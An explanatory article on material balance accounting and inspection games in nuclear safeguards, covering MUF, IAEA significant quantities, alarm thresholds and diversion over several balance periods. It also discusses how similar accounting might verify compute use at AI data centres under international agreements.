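# Material balance verification games and whether compute can be accounted for in the same way

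## What is a material balance, and what is compute accounting?

Material balance accounting is a way of checking that nobody has removed a valuable or dangerous material from a place that should hold it. The operator records how much was there at the start, what came in and what went out. These figures imply how much should be there now, which can be compared with a measurement of what is there. The method's best-known use is in nuclear safeguards. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. In *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) mention that the method can also be applied to pollutants, troops and military equipment, but add that the nuclear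 treaty stimulated the most detailed work.

Compute accounting would apply similar reasoning to AI data centres. An inspector would estimate how much arithmetic the chips at a site performed, or could have performed, and then determine how much of it the operator's declared and verified jobs account for. No treaty requires this, and the literature consists of proposals, experiments and calculations.

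### Closing the balance

A balance needs a boundary in space and one in time. The balance area is a place, often a plant or a part of one, for which it is possible to determine every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. The balance period runs from one physical stocktaking to the next. At the end of the period there are two figures for the same stock. The book stock is what the records imply: the opening stock, plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out. The physical stock is the sum of what people find on hand and measure. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between them:

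MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. Here, "receipts" also includes plutonium bred in a reactor, and "shipments" also includes radioactive decay and measured waste.

As Avenhaus and Zamir point out, matter does not vanish, so whatever entered the area is either still there or has left it. If the operator has recorded every movement, nobody has taken anything and the measurements are perfect, book and physical stock must agree and the result is zero. At a site that handles countable pieces, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects zero and treats anything else as a problem to investigate. It does not expect zero at plants that process powders, liquids or gases.

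The example below is a small plant that makes plutonium fuel and has an honest operator. The figures are invented and are in kilograms of plutonium over one year.

| | True amount | Measured amount |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Receipts | 300.0 | 300.7 |
| Shipments | 290.0 | 289.6 |
| Closing stock | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| MUF | 0.0 | 0.9 |

No material is missing, but the books are short by 0.9 kg. The IAEA's standard for plutonium fuel fabrication, which is based on operating experience from the 1970s, is a relative standard deviation of 0.005 for the balance as a whole. For the 300 kg that the plant received, that is 1.5 kg, so a shortfall of 0.9 kg is unremarkable for an honest plant. The same shortfall could also appear if somebody had taken 2 kg and measurement errors had hidden more than half of it. The inspector cannot distinguish these cases from the MUF alone and has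 to reason about probabilities.

The error in a total depends on whether the individual measurement errors are random or systematic. Suppose the 300 kg arrives in 100 cans of 3 kg, and each weighing has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 30 g. If the errors are random, meaning independent from one can to the next, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 30 g times the square root of 100, or 0.3 kg. If instead a calibration fault makes the scale read every can 1 per cent too high, the error is systematic. The errors then add up rather than cancel, and the total is 3 kg too high. Weighing everything again reduces only the random error. If the same faulty scale measured all four terms, it would inflate the book and physical stock equally, and the MUF would still be zero. But this is little help to a plant that measures solutions in tanks, powder in cans and waste in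 drums by different methods.

### Who keeps the books, and who checks them

The operator does the accounting because it handles the material every day and needs to know how much there is for its own purposes, and because no inspectorate could weigh every can in every plant. The operator divides the plant into balance areas, measures the transfers, takes a physical inventory and calculates the MUF. A national or regional authority then uses these records to report to the IAEA.

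Inspectors provide an independent check on the operator's accounts. They examine whether the records agree with one another and with the state's reports. They also pick a random sample from each group of similar items, measure the sampled items themselves, and compare the results with the operator's values. Extrapolating the differences from the sample to the whole stock gives the difference statistic, D. If inspectors have measured nothing in a group, the IAEA uses the operator's figure for that group, even in its own estimate of the MUF.

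The MUF is calculated from the operator's numbers, so an operator who falsifies records can give it any value. The difference statistic exists largely because of this weakness.

### Why this is a game

Avenhaus and Zamir begin with the ordinary statistical problem an inspector would face if plutonium could only go missing by accident. The inspector tests whether the expected MUF is zero or some positive amount, and raises an alarm when the observed value exceeds a threshold. With several balance periods, however, "some positive amount" covers many hypotheses, because the loss might fall entirely in March, in equal parts over the year, or in any other pattern. A test that is good against one pattern may be poor against another, and someone diverting plutonium can choose the pattern, possibly knowing which test the inspector uses.

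Verifying a material balance is a game because the operator being inspected can strategically manipulate the data to conceal an illegal action (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). The operator chooses whether to divert material, how much, when and from which items, and whether to falsify the records. The inspector chooses a test, which is a rule for deciding which observations trigger an alarm.

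In the simplest version that Avenhaus and Zamir analyse, an honest year without an alarm is worth zero to both sides. An undetected diversion is worth 1 to the operator and −1 to the inspector, for whom it is the worst outcome. An alarm is a loss for both sides, and a guilty operator loses more than an innocent one. These payoffs rule out an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) in which the operator is certain to be honest. An inspector who was sure of honesty would never raise an alarm, so the operator would gain by diverting. If diversion were certain, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and the operator would do better to be honest. This reasoning assumes that the inspector cannot commit to a test beforehand. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir model an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it as a leadership game, which they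 argue fits inspection naturally.

Two probabilities describe how well a test performs, whatever the payoffs. The false-alarm probability, alpha, is the chance that an honest operator triggers an alarm. The IAEA fixes alpha before running a test and generally keeps it small, for example at 1 per cent, to limit the number of false alarms it has to investigate. The detection probability is the chance that a violation of a stated size triggers an alarm. For a given set of measurements, lowering the alarm threshold raises both probabilities.

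The size of the diversion has to be stated because any test will almost certainly miss a diversion of one gram, which is too small to matter. An inspector must therefore decide what total is worth detecting, called the goal quantity, M. Avenhaus and Zamir treat M as a "critical mass" in their model. A smaller diversion is worthless to the operator and harmless to the inspector, and a larger one has the same effect as one of exactly M. This is crude, since a state could divert half the material for a bomb this year and the rest next year, but it gives the model a fixed amount to detect.

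For nuclear material, the IAEA bases its standard on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% uranium-235 or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium |
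| Thorium | 20 t |

The amounts allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacture. The glossary warns against confusing them with critical masses in physics, the amounts that sustain a chain reaction, so the label in the game model is a little unfortunate. At the small plant above, 8 kg is more than five standard deviations of the balance, but it would be about half a standard deviation at a plant ten times larger with the same relative accuracy.

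### From plutonium to chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared nuclear verification with verifying rules on large-scale AI training. For nuclear material, states declare how much they have and where, and international inspectors verify the accounts, largely by measuring on site. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verification for AI would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control has managed. The preparation includes methods for inspecting chips without exposing secrets, which Baker thought still needed research and development.

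A chip-hour is one AI chip available, or in use, for one hour. Chips can sit idle, so an account has to specify which is meant. An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. A treaty could use either a total or a rate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold as a quantity above which a violation becomes possible, and allows for stating it in either form.

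Multiplying a chip's peak rate by its hours of use gives the most operations it could have performed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) give a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's A100 chip when it works with 16-bit numbers, so one chip-hour amounts to at most about 1.1 × 10^18 operations. They cite US Executive Order 14110, which for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold at peak rate would take about 89 million A100 chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for just over a year.

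Real chips fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data. They also repeat some operations, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak rate that goes into operations the model needs, excluding repeats. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip executes, including repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. If those chips could have executed 2.5 × 10^25 in the same time at peak, the MFU is 40 per cent and the HFU is 60 per cent.

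An agreement that limits training compute, or attaches duties to runs above a certain size, needs compute accounting because a signatory could otherwise run a forbidden job on the same chips as the permitted ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a separate verification goal of confirming that the use of known AI data centres is accounted for. Finding undeclared data centres is a different task, and a balance cannot help with it because inspectors can only draw a boundary around sites they know about. According to Baker, the IAEA's earlier nuclear verification system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

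*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a procedure for a known site. The operator shows what the chips were doing, partly by re-executing pieces of the declared jobs. The inspector then subtracts the verified use from the total compute the chips could have delivered. If the remainder, the unaccounted compute, is too small for a forbidden training run, the site passes. The unaccounted compute corresponds to the MUF, and the smallest run worth forbidding corresponds to the 8 kg. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance through arrangements that include this one, but they expect that an operator could circumvent the technical versions until research has made substantial progress.

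The example of the repeated calculations shows why the test that works for plutonium might not work for computation. A data centre's books, like a plutonium plant's, can fail to balance even when the operator is honest. But the plant's 0.9 kg came from measurement error, which scatters around zero and which better instruments would reduce. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations really took place, always push the total in the same direction, and depend on how the operator chose to run the job. An inspector can also weigh the plutonium that is still in the plant at the end of the year, whereas an executed operation leaves no stock to measure.

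## How large must a discrepancy be before the inspector raises an alarm?

The small plant's 0.9 kg shortfall was unremarkable because the balance had a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. An inspector has to decide beforehand which shortfalls would be remarkable, to avoid arguing over every missing kilogram afterwards. With a single balance period, the rule is simply that the inspector raises an alarm if the MUF exceeds some threshold. It is harder to say how small a diversion this rule can detect and how often it may raise a false alarm. We assume for now that the operator keeps truthful records, so any plutonium taken appears in full as missing stock.

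### The test for a single period

Avenhaus and Zamir model the MUF as a normally distributed random variable with standard deviation sigma, which is a reasonable approximation when the error of a balance is the sum of many small errors. The mean is zero if nobody has taken anything and M if the operator has diverted an amount M, with the same sigma in both cases. The inspector sees one value of the MUF and has to decide which of the two distributions it came from.

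Let z be the value that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds with probability alpha. For an alpha of 5 per cent, z is 1.645, and for 1 per cent it is 2.326. An honest operator then triggers an alarm with probability alpha if the inspector sets

threshold = z × sigma

At the small plant the threshold is 2.5 kg for an alpha of 5 per cent and 3.5 kg for 1 per cent. If no material were diverted, the plant would still show a shortfall of 0.9 kg or more in about 27 years out of 100.

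Now suppose the operator has taken M. The alarm sounds if M plus the measurement error exceeds the threshold. Writing Phi(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, this happens with

detection probability = Phi(M/sigma − z)

For a given alpha, no other rule based on the same MUF can do better than a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test raises an alarm at the values of MUF that are most probable under diversion relative to their probability under honesty. The ratio of the two probabilities at an observed MUF of x is exp(Mx/sigma² − M²/2sigma²), which increases with x, so the best alarm region is everything above a threshold. The threshold depends on sigma and alpha but not on M, so the inspector can set it without guessing how much a thief would want to take, and needs M only to work out how likely the test is to detect the diversion.

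| Diversion, in multiples of sigma | Detection probability, alpha = 5% | Detection probability, alpha = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 3.29 | 95% | 83% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |

The row for 3.29 comes from requiring 95 per cent detection with 5 per cent false alarms. Phi reaches 0.95 at 1.645, so M/sigma − 1.645 must be at least 1.645, and M must be at least 3.29 sigma. If M is smaller, the inspector has to accept a lower detection probability, more false alarms, or both.

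The alarm sounds at a shortfall of 1.645 sigma, half of 3.29 sigma, and a diversion exactly as large as that threshold goes undetected half the time. The probability that an alarm reflects a real diversion depends on how common diversion was to begin with, which the test does not measure, so an alarm does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody has diverted material. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plant-years each include a diversion of 3.29 sigma. The test catches 9 or 10 of them, but it also produces about 50 false alarms in the other 990 years, so roughly five alarms in six are false.

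### What goes into sigma

If the errors in the opening stock, the net flow and the closing stock are independent, their variances add, and sigma is the square root of the sum. Each of these variances has a random and a systematic part. Take a total T that the operator measures in n equal batches. Each measurement has a random error with relative standard deviation r, and all of them share a systematic error with relative standard deviation q. The variance of the measured total is

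T² × (r²/n + q²)

Dividing the material into more batches reduces only the random error. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg (the number of batches is invented). A random error of 1 per cent per batch contributes a standard deviation of 4 kg to the annual total, and a systematic error of 1 per cent contributes 80 kg. Together they come to 80.1 kg. An error of 1 per cent in a large plant's total annual throughput must therefore be mostly systematic, and the remedy is better calibration or a better method. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* is accordingly organised by method, with separate tables for, among others, measuring plutonium mass from gamma rays and from neutrons.

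The largest term also accounts for most of the total when errors from different categories are combined. If the plant measures its product by a different method with an independent systematic error of 0.3 per cent, that method contributes an error of 24 kg, but the combined figure rises only from 80 to about 84 kg.

Systematic errors cause a further problem that is not visible in the formula. A random error is drawn afresh at each measurement, but a calibration fault stays until somebody corrects it. An alpha of 5 per cent is therefore an average over all the calibrations the plant might have had. If its instruments overstate receipts by 2 per cent, an honest plant of this size will show a loss of about 160 kg every year until the fault is corrected, and would trigger an alarm in most years rather than one year in twenty.

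### Eight tonnes of plutonium a year

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The standard example is the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, puts the significant quantity of 8 kg at about 0.1 per cent of its annual plutonium throughput, which makes the throughput about 8 tonnes. He also gives the measurement uncertainty that the IAEA took as the international standard for reprocessing plants around 1990: 1 per cent, twice the half per cent that its glossary gives for plutonium fuel fabrication. With one balance a year, the test gives

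- sigma = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg
- alarm threshold at an alpha of 5 per cent = 1.645 × 80 kg = 132 kg
- loss detectable with 95 per cent probability = 3.29 × 80 kg = 263 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. At an alpha of 1 per cent it would be 318 kg. A diversion of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, is a tenth of sigma, so the first row of the table applies. The inspector raises an alarm with a probability of 6 per cent if the operator has taken that amount, and 5 per cent if the operator has taken nothing.

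The detectable loss falls in proportion to the measurement error. With an error of 0.3 per cent, it falls to 79 kg, still about ten significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95 per cent probability would require a sigma of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the throughput, which is more than thirty times better than the standard.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew attention to this in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* As Lyman reports it, Miller calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho. Miller used the same formula, 3.29 times the relative error times the throughput, so he must have assumed a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes a year rather than 8. Lyman says a diversion must exceed this figure before one could conclude with 95 per cent certainty that it had occurred. Strictly, the figure is the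 diversion that would set off the alarm with 95 per cent probability, though the plant is equally hard to safeguard under either interpretation.

Miller also objected to the goal the IAEA used in practice. The IAEA's stated goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month. It acknowledged that it could not meet the quantity part of this goal at large plants, so it worked instead to an "accountancy verification goal" based on what current instruments could be expected to detect. An inspectorate can always meet a goal defined that way. Miller held that the original goals were reasonable performance criteria. He thought the credibility of international safeguards depended on them, and that they would push national accounting systems to be strict enough to deter theft by insiders. He also pointed out that instruments are poor at measuring the plutonium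 in waste such as cladding hulls, the metal tubes left after the fuel dissolves. The uncertainty therefore grows as the waste accumulates.

The IAEA dropped the accountancy verification goal from its criteria in 1991. Some observers called this a tightening of standards. Lyman thinks it could equally be seen as a way of hiding how little conventional accounting can detect. His reading is hard to dismiss, because removing a relaxed goal does not reduce the measurement uncertainty, sigma.

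Defenders of safeguards at such plants reply that inspectors supplement the annual account with cameras and seals, which can show that nobody has opened a container or entered a store since the last measurement. Operators can also close balances every few days or weeks, so less material passes through in each period. Defenders also argue that a state that wanted a few bombs would be more likely to build a small secret plant than to skim plutonium from a heavily inspected one.

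This argument has some merit. If cameras and seals independently had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a diversion of 8 kg, the overall chance of detection would be 53 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the account alone. But the account would then add only three percentage points, so it is odd that the IAEA calls the cameras the supplement. Its reason is that only the account can show positively that nothing is missing. A camera can show that nobody came through a door, but it does not measure the plutonium dissolved in a pipe. Lyman also doubts that frequent balances perform as promised. He cites a leak at the Thorp plant in Britain that went unnoticed for months, although the plant's owner had described such accounting as fully operational. The argument about the secret plant depends on what particular states probably intend, but an inspectorate that has to treat its members alike cannot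 set its standards by which of them seem trustworthy.

### Who chooses the false-alarm probability?

The guideline of a 5 per cent false alarm probability (alpha) and a 90 to 95 per cent detection probability came from the IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation in the 1970s. Lyman considers it too lax. He argues that most people accept an occasional false alarm at airport security to help prevent an attack, and that plutonium safeguards should likewise allow more false alarms to improve the chance of detection.

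Whether raising alpha would help depends on M/sigma. When the diversion is twice sigma, raising alpha from 5 to 20 per cent lifts the detection probability from 64 to 88 per cent, which might well justify the extra false alarms. For 8 kg at the large plant, the same change lifts it from 6 to 23 per cent, but nearly all of that increase comes from raising more alarms whether or not material has been diverted. An inspector who ignored the measurements and raised an alarm at random in one year out of five would have a detection probability of 20 per cent.

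The choice of alpha depends on what each side stands to lose, so statistics alone cannot settle it. Six positive parameters describe the payoffs, following Avenhaus and Okada's *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992). Each cell gives the operator's payoff first and the inspector's second.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator complies | 0, 0 | −f, −e |
| Operator diverts M | +d, −c | −b, −a |

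The operator gains d from an undetected diversion, loses b from a detected one and loses f from a false alarm, where f is smaller than b. The inspector loses c from an undetected diversion, a from a detected one and e from a false alarm, where c exceeds a and a exceeds e. Avenhaus and Zamir rank a detected diversion as worse for the inspector than a false alarm because even a detected diversion is a failure of safeguards, which were meant to prevent it.

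The size of b depends partly on politics. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that any violation of IAEA safeguards also violates the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so b should include other states' response to the treaty breach.

The game separates into two parts. In the inner game, alpha is fixed and the operator has already decided to divert. The operator wants to maximize the miss probability, beta, and the inspector wants to minimize it. These are their only goals, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. With one balance period, the two sides have little to choose. The operator takes M, the inspector applies the threshold test, and beta is 1 − Phi(M/sigma − z).

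*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of *Compliance Quantified*, questions inspection theory's heavy reliance on this zero-sum model. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, and in practice the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases, yet the model rules out legal behavior by assumption. The chapter therefore keeps the zero-sum game as an inner component of a larger, non-zero-sum game, in which the inspector chooses alpha and the inspected party decides whether to comply.

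### When does the operator comply?

An operator who diverts M gains d with probability beta and loses b otherwise, so the expected payoff is

d × beta − b × (1 − beta) = −b + (b + d) × beta

An operator who complies has only false alarms to fear, and expects −f × alpha. Compliance is at least as good as diversion if −b + (b + d) × beta is no greater than −f × alpha, that is, if

beta ≤ (b − f × alpha) / (b + d)

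If false alarms do the operator no harm, this means that the miss probability must not exceed b/(b + d). When the operator loses three times as much from a detected violation as it gains from an undetected one, a detection probability of 25 per cent is enough. A detection probability of 95 per cent would be needed only if the gain were nineteen times the loss. The IAEA's guideline is thus much stricter than is needed to deter an operator who has a good deal to lose, although an inspectorate might reasonably want such a margin, since it does not know b and d.

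Raising alpha lowers beta, which makes diversion less attractive, but it also makes compliance less attractive, because an honest operator faces more false accusations and loses f with each one. If f were as large as b, a falsely accused operator would lose as much as one caught diverting, and an inspector who raised an alarm every year would give operators no reason to comply.

As long as f is smaller than b, some alpha deters the operator. When alpha is 0, the inspector never raises an alarm, beta is 1, and the condition fails. When alpha is 1, the inspector always raises an alarm, beta is 0, and the condition holds. In between, beta falls along a convex curve while the right-hand side falls along a straight line, so the two cross exactly once, at the smallest alpha for which the operator complies.

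Let d be 1, f be 0.2, and b be 1, 3 or 9. The entries below are the smallest false-alarm probabilities that achieve deterrence.

| Diversion, in multiples of sigma | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (alarms drawn by lot) | 56% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.1 (8 kg at the large plant) | 51% | 23% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

In each column the detection probability at the crossing point is nearly constant, a little above 50, 25 and 10 per cent respectively, but the false alarm rate needed to reach it varies from row to row. In the first row, a case that Avenhaus and Zamir work out, the inspector has no measurements and raises alarms at random. Deterrence is possible even then, at an alpha of d/(b + d − f), because a random alarm can also catch a violator.

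In the second row, where the diversion is 8 kg, an annual account of 8 tonnes of plutonium at 1 per cent accuracy is little better for the inspector than drawing lots. If alpha stays at the guideline of 5 per cent, the detection probability is 6 per cent. With the same d and f, the operator then complies only if the loss from a detected violation is more than about fifteen times the gain from an undetected one. The consequences for a state like Japan may be that severe, but then the deterrence comes from the consequences and the measurements add almost nothing to it.

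This qualifies Miller's criticism but does not refute it. A detection probability far below 95 per cent does not by itself show that safeguards fail to deter. But if what matters is whether an alarm is informative, the small difference between 6 and 5 per cent is a serious failing whatever the payoffs are.

### Announcing the test first

The smallest deterring alpha matters in two different games, and they end differently. In one of them the inspector cannot bind itself and chooses a test while the operator chooses whether to divert. As in the simplest version of the game, certain honesty is then not an equilibrium. Avenhaus and Zamir show that alpha settles at the crossing point, where the operator is indifferent between the two courses and diverts with some probability between 0 and 1. What fixes that probability is the inspector's own willingness to stay at this alpha. A slightly higher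 alpha costs e in those cases where the operator is honest, and saves c − a in those additional cases where it exposes a diversion. The two balance when

probability of diversion = e / (e + (c − a) × k)

where k is the amount by which beta falls for each unit of increase in alpha. For the normal test, k equals the probability ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, evaluated at the threshold.

Suppose b = 1, d = 1 and f = 0.2, and the inspector's losses are c = 1, a = 0.5 and e = 0.2. If the diversion is twice sigma, alpha is 2.3 per cent, k is about 7.3, and the operator diverts with a probability of 5 per cent. If the diversion is a tenth of sigma, k is close to 1 and the probability is 29 per cent. Poor measurements, which raise sigma, thus lead to more cheating as well as more false alarms.

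Now suppose the inspector moves first, announcing which observations will lead to an alarm. Avenhaus and Okada call this the inspector-leadership principle. The operator then decides whether to behave legally and, if not, how to divert. The inspector can predict the operator's response to any announcement. The operator diverts if the announced alpha is too small and complies if it meets the deterrence condition, in which case the inspector loses only e × alpha. Because a exceeds e, the inspector prefers this to any outcome in which the operator diverts. So the inspector announces the smallest alpha that deters diversion.

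At that value the operator is indifferent between complying and diverting, but in equilibrium it must comply. If it diverted with any positive probability, the inspector could announce a slightly higher alpha, which would make compliance strictly better for the operator and remove the risk of diversion at almost no loss to the inspector. A still smaller increase would always do the same, so the inspector would have no best announcement and there would be no equilibrium.

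The test is therefore the same in both games, with the same alpha and threshold, and so is the operator's expected payoff. Only the probability of diversion changes, falling from 5 per cent to zero in the numerical example, which reduces the inspector's expected loss from about 0.043 to about 0.005. Keeping the threshold secret would not help the inspector here, because the threshold test is already the best reply to a diverting operator's strategy, and an operator who knows the threshold still cannot control the measurement errors.

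The operator has to believe the announcement. If the operator complies, every alarm is false, and the inspector knows this. The inspector would be better off letting the matter drop each time, but an inspector that does so has gone back to the game without commitment. Avenhaus and Okada observe that various international safeguards systems do use the leadership principle. But the inspector must also commit to acting when a reading exceeds the threshold, which is harder than publishing the threshold.

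The payoffs depend on what the operator did, not on what the inspector measured. Avenhaus and Zamir acknowledge that this assumes an investigation after the alarm will find any diversion that took place. If half of all guilty operators explained away the alarm and kept the material, the chance of an alarm would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. With b = 3, d = 1, a diversion of one sigma and losses from false alarms ignored, the inspector would need alarms in 50 per cent of diversions instead of 25, and alpha would have to rise from about 5 to 16 per cent.

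## What if a diversion is spread over several balance periods?

When a year is split into twelve monthly balance periods instead of one, an operator who has decided to take 8 kg of plutonium must also choose how much to take each month. The inspector has to choose a test without knowing that schedule.

Avenhaus and Zamir begin with a version of this game in which timing has no value in itself. The operator decides at the outset how to split the total M over n periods and cannot revise the plan. The inspector waits until all n balances are in, then decides whether to raise an alarm. The inspector may use any decision rule whose false-alarm probability over the whole sequence is at most alpha. The records are truthful, as in the single-period test.

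### Why neighbouring balances are correlated

The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so a single measurement enters two balances with opposite signs. Suppose the stock measurement at the end of January is 2 kg too low. January's balance then shows a false loss of 2 kg, and February's, which starts from the same low figure, shows a false gain of 2 kg.

Take a plant with three periods, where each stocktaking has a standard deviation of 2 kg and each period's net flow (receipts minus shipments) has one of 1 kg, all errors being independent. The variance of each balance is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, so its standard deviation is 3 kg. The covariance of two neighbouring balances, which measures how far their errors move together, is minus the variance of the stocktaking they share, or −4. Periods 1 and 3 share no measurement. The covariance matrix, Σ, collects these numbers:

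| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 9 | −4 | 0 |
| Period 2 | −4 | 9 | −4 |
| Period 3 | 0 | −4 | 9 |

The negative sign depends on the errors being independent. A calibration fault that persists from one period to the next shifts all the balances in the same direction, and a large enough fault outweighs the effect of the shared stocktaking.

### Solving the game

The operator's split is μ, a column of n amounts that add up to M, and **1** is a column of n ones. A prime turns a column into a row, so **1**'μ is the sum of the amounts.

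Suppose for a moment that the inspector knows μ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma again gives the best test, which is to raise an alarm when a certain weighted sum of the balances is too large. The weights are the entries of Σ⁻¹μ, and the test has

detection probability = Phi(√(μ'Σ⁻¹μ) − z)

The square root does the work that M/sigma did in the single-period formula.

An operator who expects the best test for whatever split it chooses will make μ'Σ⁻¹μ as small as possible, subject to **1**'μ = M. At the minimum, moving a gram from one period to another must make no difference, which means that all the entries of Σ⁻¹μ are equal. Hence μ is a multiple of Σ**1**, and the multiple follows from the requirement that the amounts add up to M:

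μ* = M Σ**1** / (**1**'Σ**1**)

The inspector's weights against this split are the entries of Σ⁻¹μ*, and the operator has just made those equal. The best test against μ* therefore simply adds up the balances. The sum has variance **1**'Σ**1**, so

detection probability = Phi(M/√(**1**'Σ**1**) − z)

Neither side gains by changing its strategy. The inspector has no test that does better against μ*. The operator can't lower the chance of detection by splitting the diversion differently, because the expected value of the sum is M for every split. The inspector can therefore announce the test without losing anything.

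Each entry of Σ**1** is the covariance of one period's balance with the total, so the operator takes most in the periods that contribute most to the total error. A covariance can be negative if the errors are correlated in certain ways, and the formula then implies that the operator puts material back. For two periods of very unequal precision, Avenhaus and Zamir find an additional equilibrium in which the operator takes everything in the period with the poorer measurements. With independent errors, as in the example, none of the covariances is negative.

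### Three periods and 8 kg

In the example, the rows of Σ add up to 5, 1 and 5, and the variance of the sum is 11. With M = 8 kg the operator takes 8 × 5/11, 8 × 1/11 and 8 × 5/11, or about 3.6, 0.7 and 3.6 kg. The sum has a standard deviation of 3.32 kg, and at an alpha of 5 per cent the inspector detects the diversion with a probability of Phi(8/3.32 − 1.645), or about 78 per cent.

The operator takes little in the middle period because the inspector can correct that balance using the ones before and after it. An error in the stocktaking between periods 1 and 2 affects their balances in opposite directions, as does an error in the stocktaking between periods 2 and 3. An inspector who knew that all 8 kg had left in period 2 would weight the three balances 4:9:4, using the outer two to offset the stocktaking errors, and would detect the loss about 96 per cent of the time.

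An inspector could also test each period separately. To keep the overall alpha at 5 per cent, each test may then have a false-alarm probability of only about 1.7 per cent, which puts its threshold at 6.4 kg. (The figures for separate tests here ignore the correlation between balances.)

| Test | Operator takes 3.6, 0.7 and 3.6 kg | Operator takes 8 kg in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three balances | 78% | 78% |
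| Best test for a loss in period 2 | 52% | 96% |
| Three separate tests | 35% | 72% |

Separate tests do badly because the amount taken in any single period does not stand out from a standard deviation of 3 kg. The operator could lower their detection probability further, to 29 per cent, by taking an even 2.7 kg per period. The specialised test works very well if the inspector has guessed the diversion pattern correctly, but an operator who knew of the test could lower its detection probability to 45 per cent by taking 4 kg in each of the first and last periods.

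### More stocktakings do not help to detect the total

When the inspector adds the balances, each intermediate stocktaking is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The sum is the opening stock of period 1, plus all the net flows, minus the closing stock of period 3. Its variance is 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, as before. An inspector who drew up a single balance covering all three periods would get the same sum and the same 78 per cent.

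Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence*, credit this result to a 1981 article by Avenhaus and Jaech, *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*. The result looks paradoxical because extra measurements cannot make an inspector worse informed. The extra measurements help against most splits, as the 96 per cent shows, but there is always one split against which they are useless, and an operator who understands the problem will choose it. The 78 per cent is therefore the highest detection probability an inspector can guarantee whatever the operator does.

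The same cancellation occurs when an inspector divides a plant into smaller balance areas. Plutonium that moves from one area to another is a shipment from the first and a receipt in the second, so an error in measuring the transfer raises one balance and lowers the other. Suppose each of two areas has an error of 2 kg from its own stocks and outside flows, and the transfer between them adds a shared error of 3 kg. Each area's balance then has a variance of 13, but the variance of their sum is only 8. Testing the sum detects a loss of 8 kg with a probability of 88 per cent, wherever the loss occurred. If the inspector knew that the whole loss came from one particular area, the probability would rise to 92 per cent. Separate balances are more useful after an alarm, when the inspector has to find out where the material went.

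### When it matters how soon the alarm comes

If an operator takes 8 kg in January, the sum test cannot reveal it until December. In the model, this delay does not lower the inspector's payoff. Avenhaus and Okada observe that an inspector with such payoffs need not raise an alarm before the last stage, because waiting only adds information. But the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium was detection within a month. Avenhaus and colleagues describe a conflict between testing as late as possible, which gives a high detection probability, and testing often, which gives early detection.

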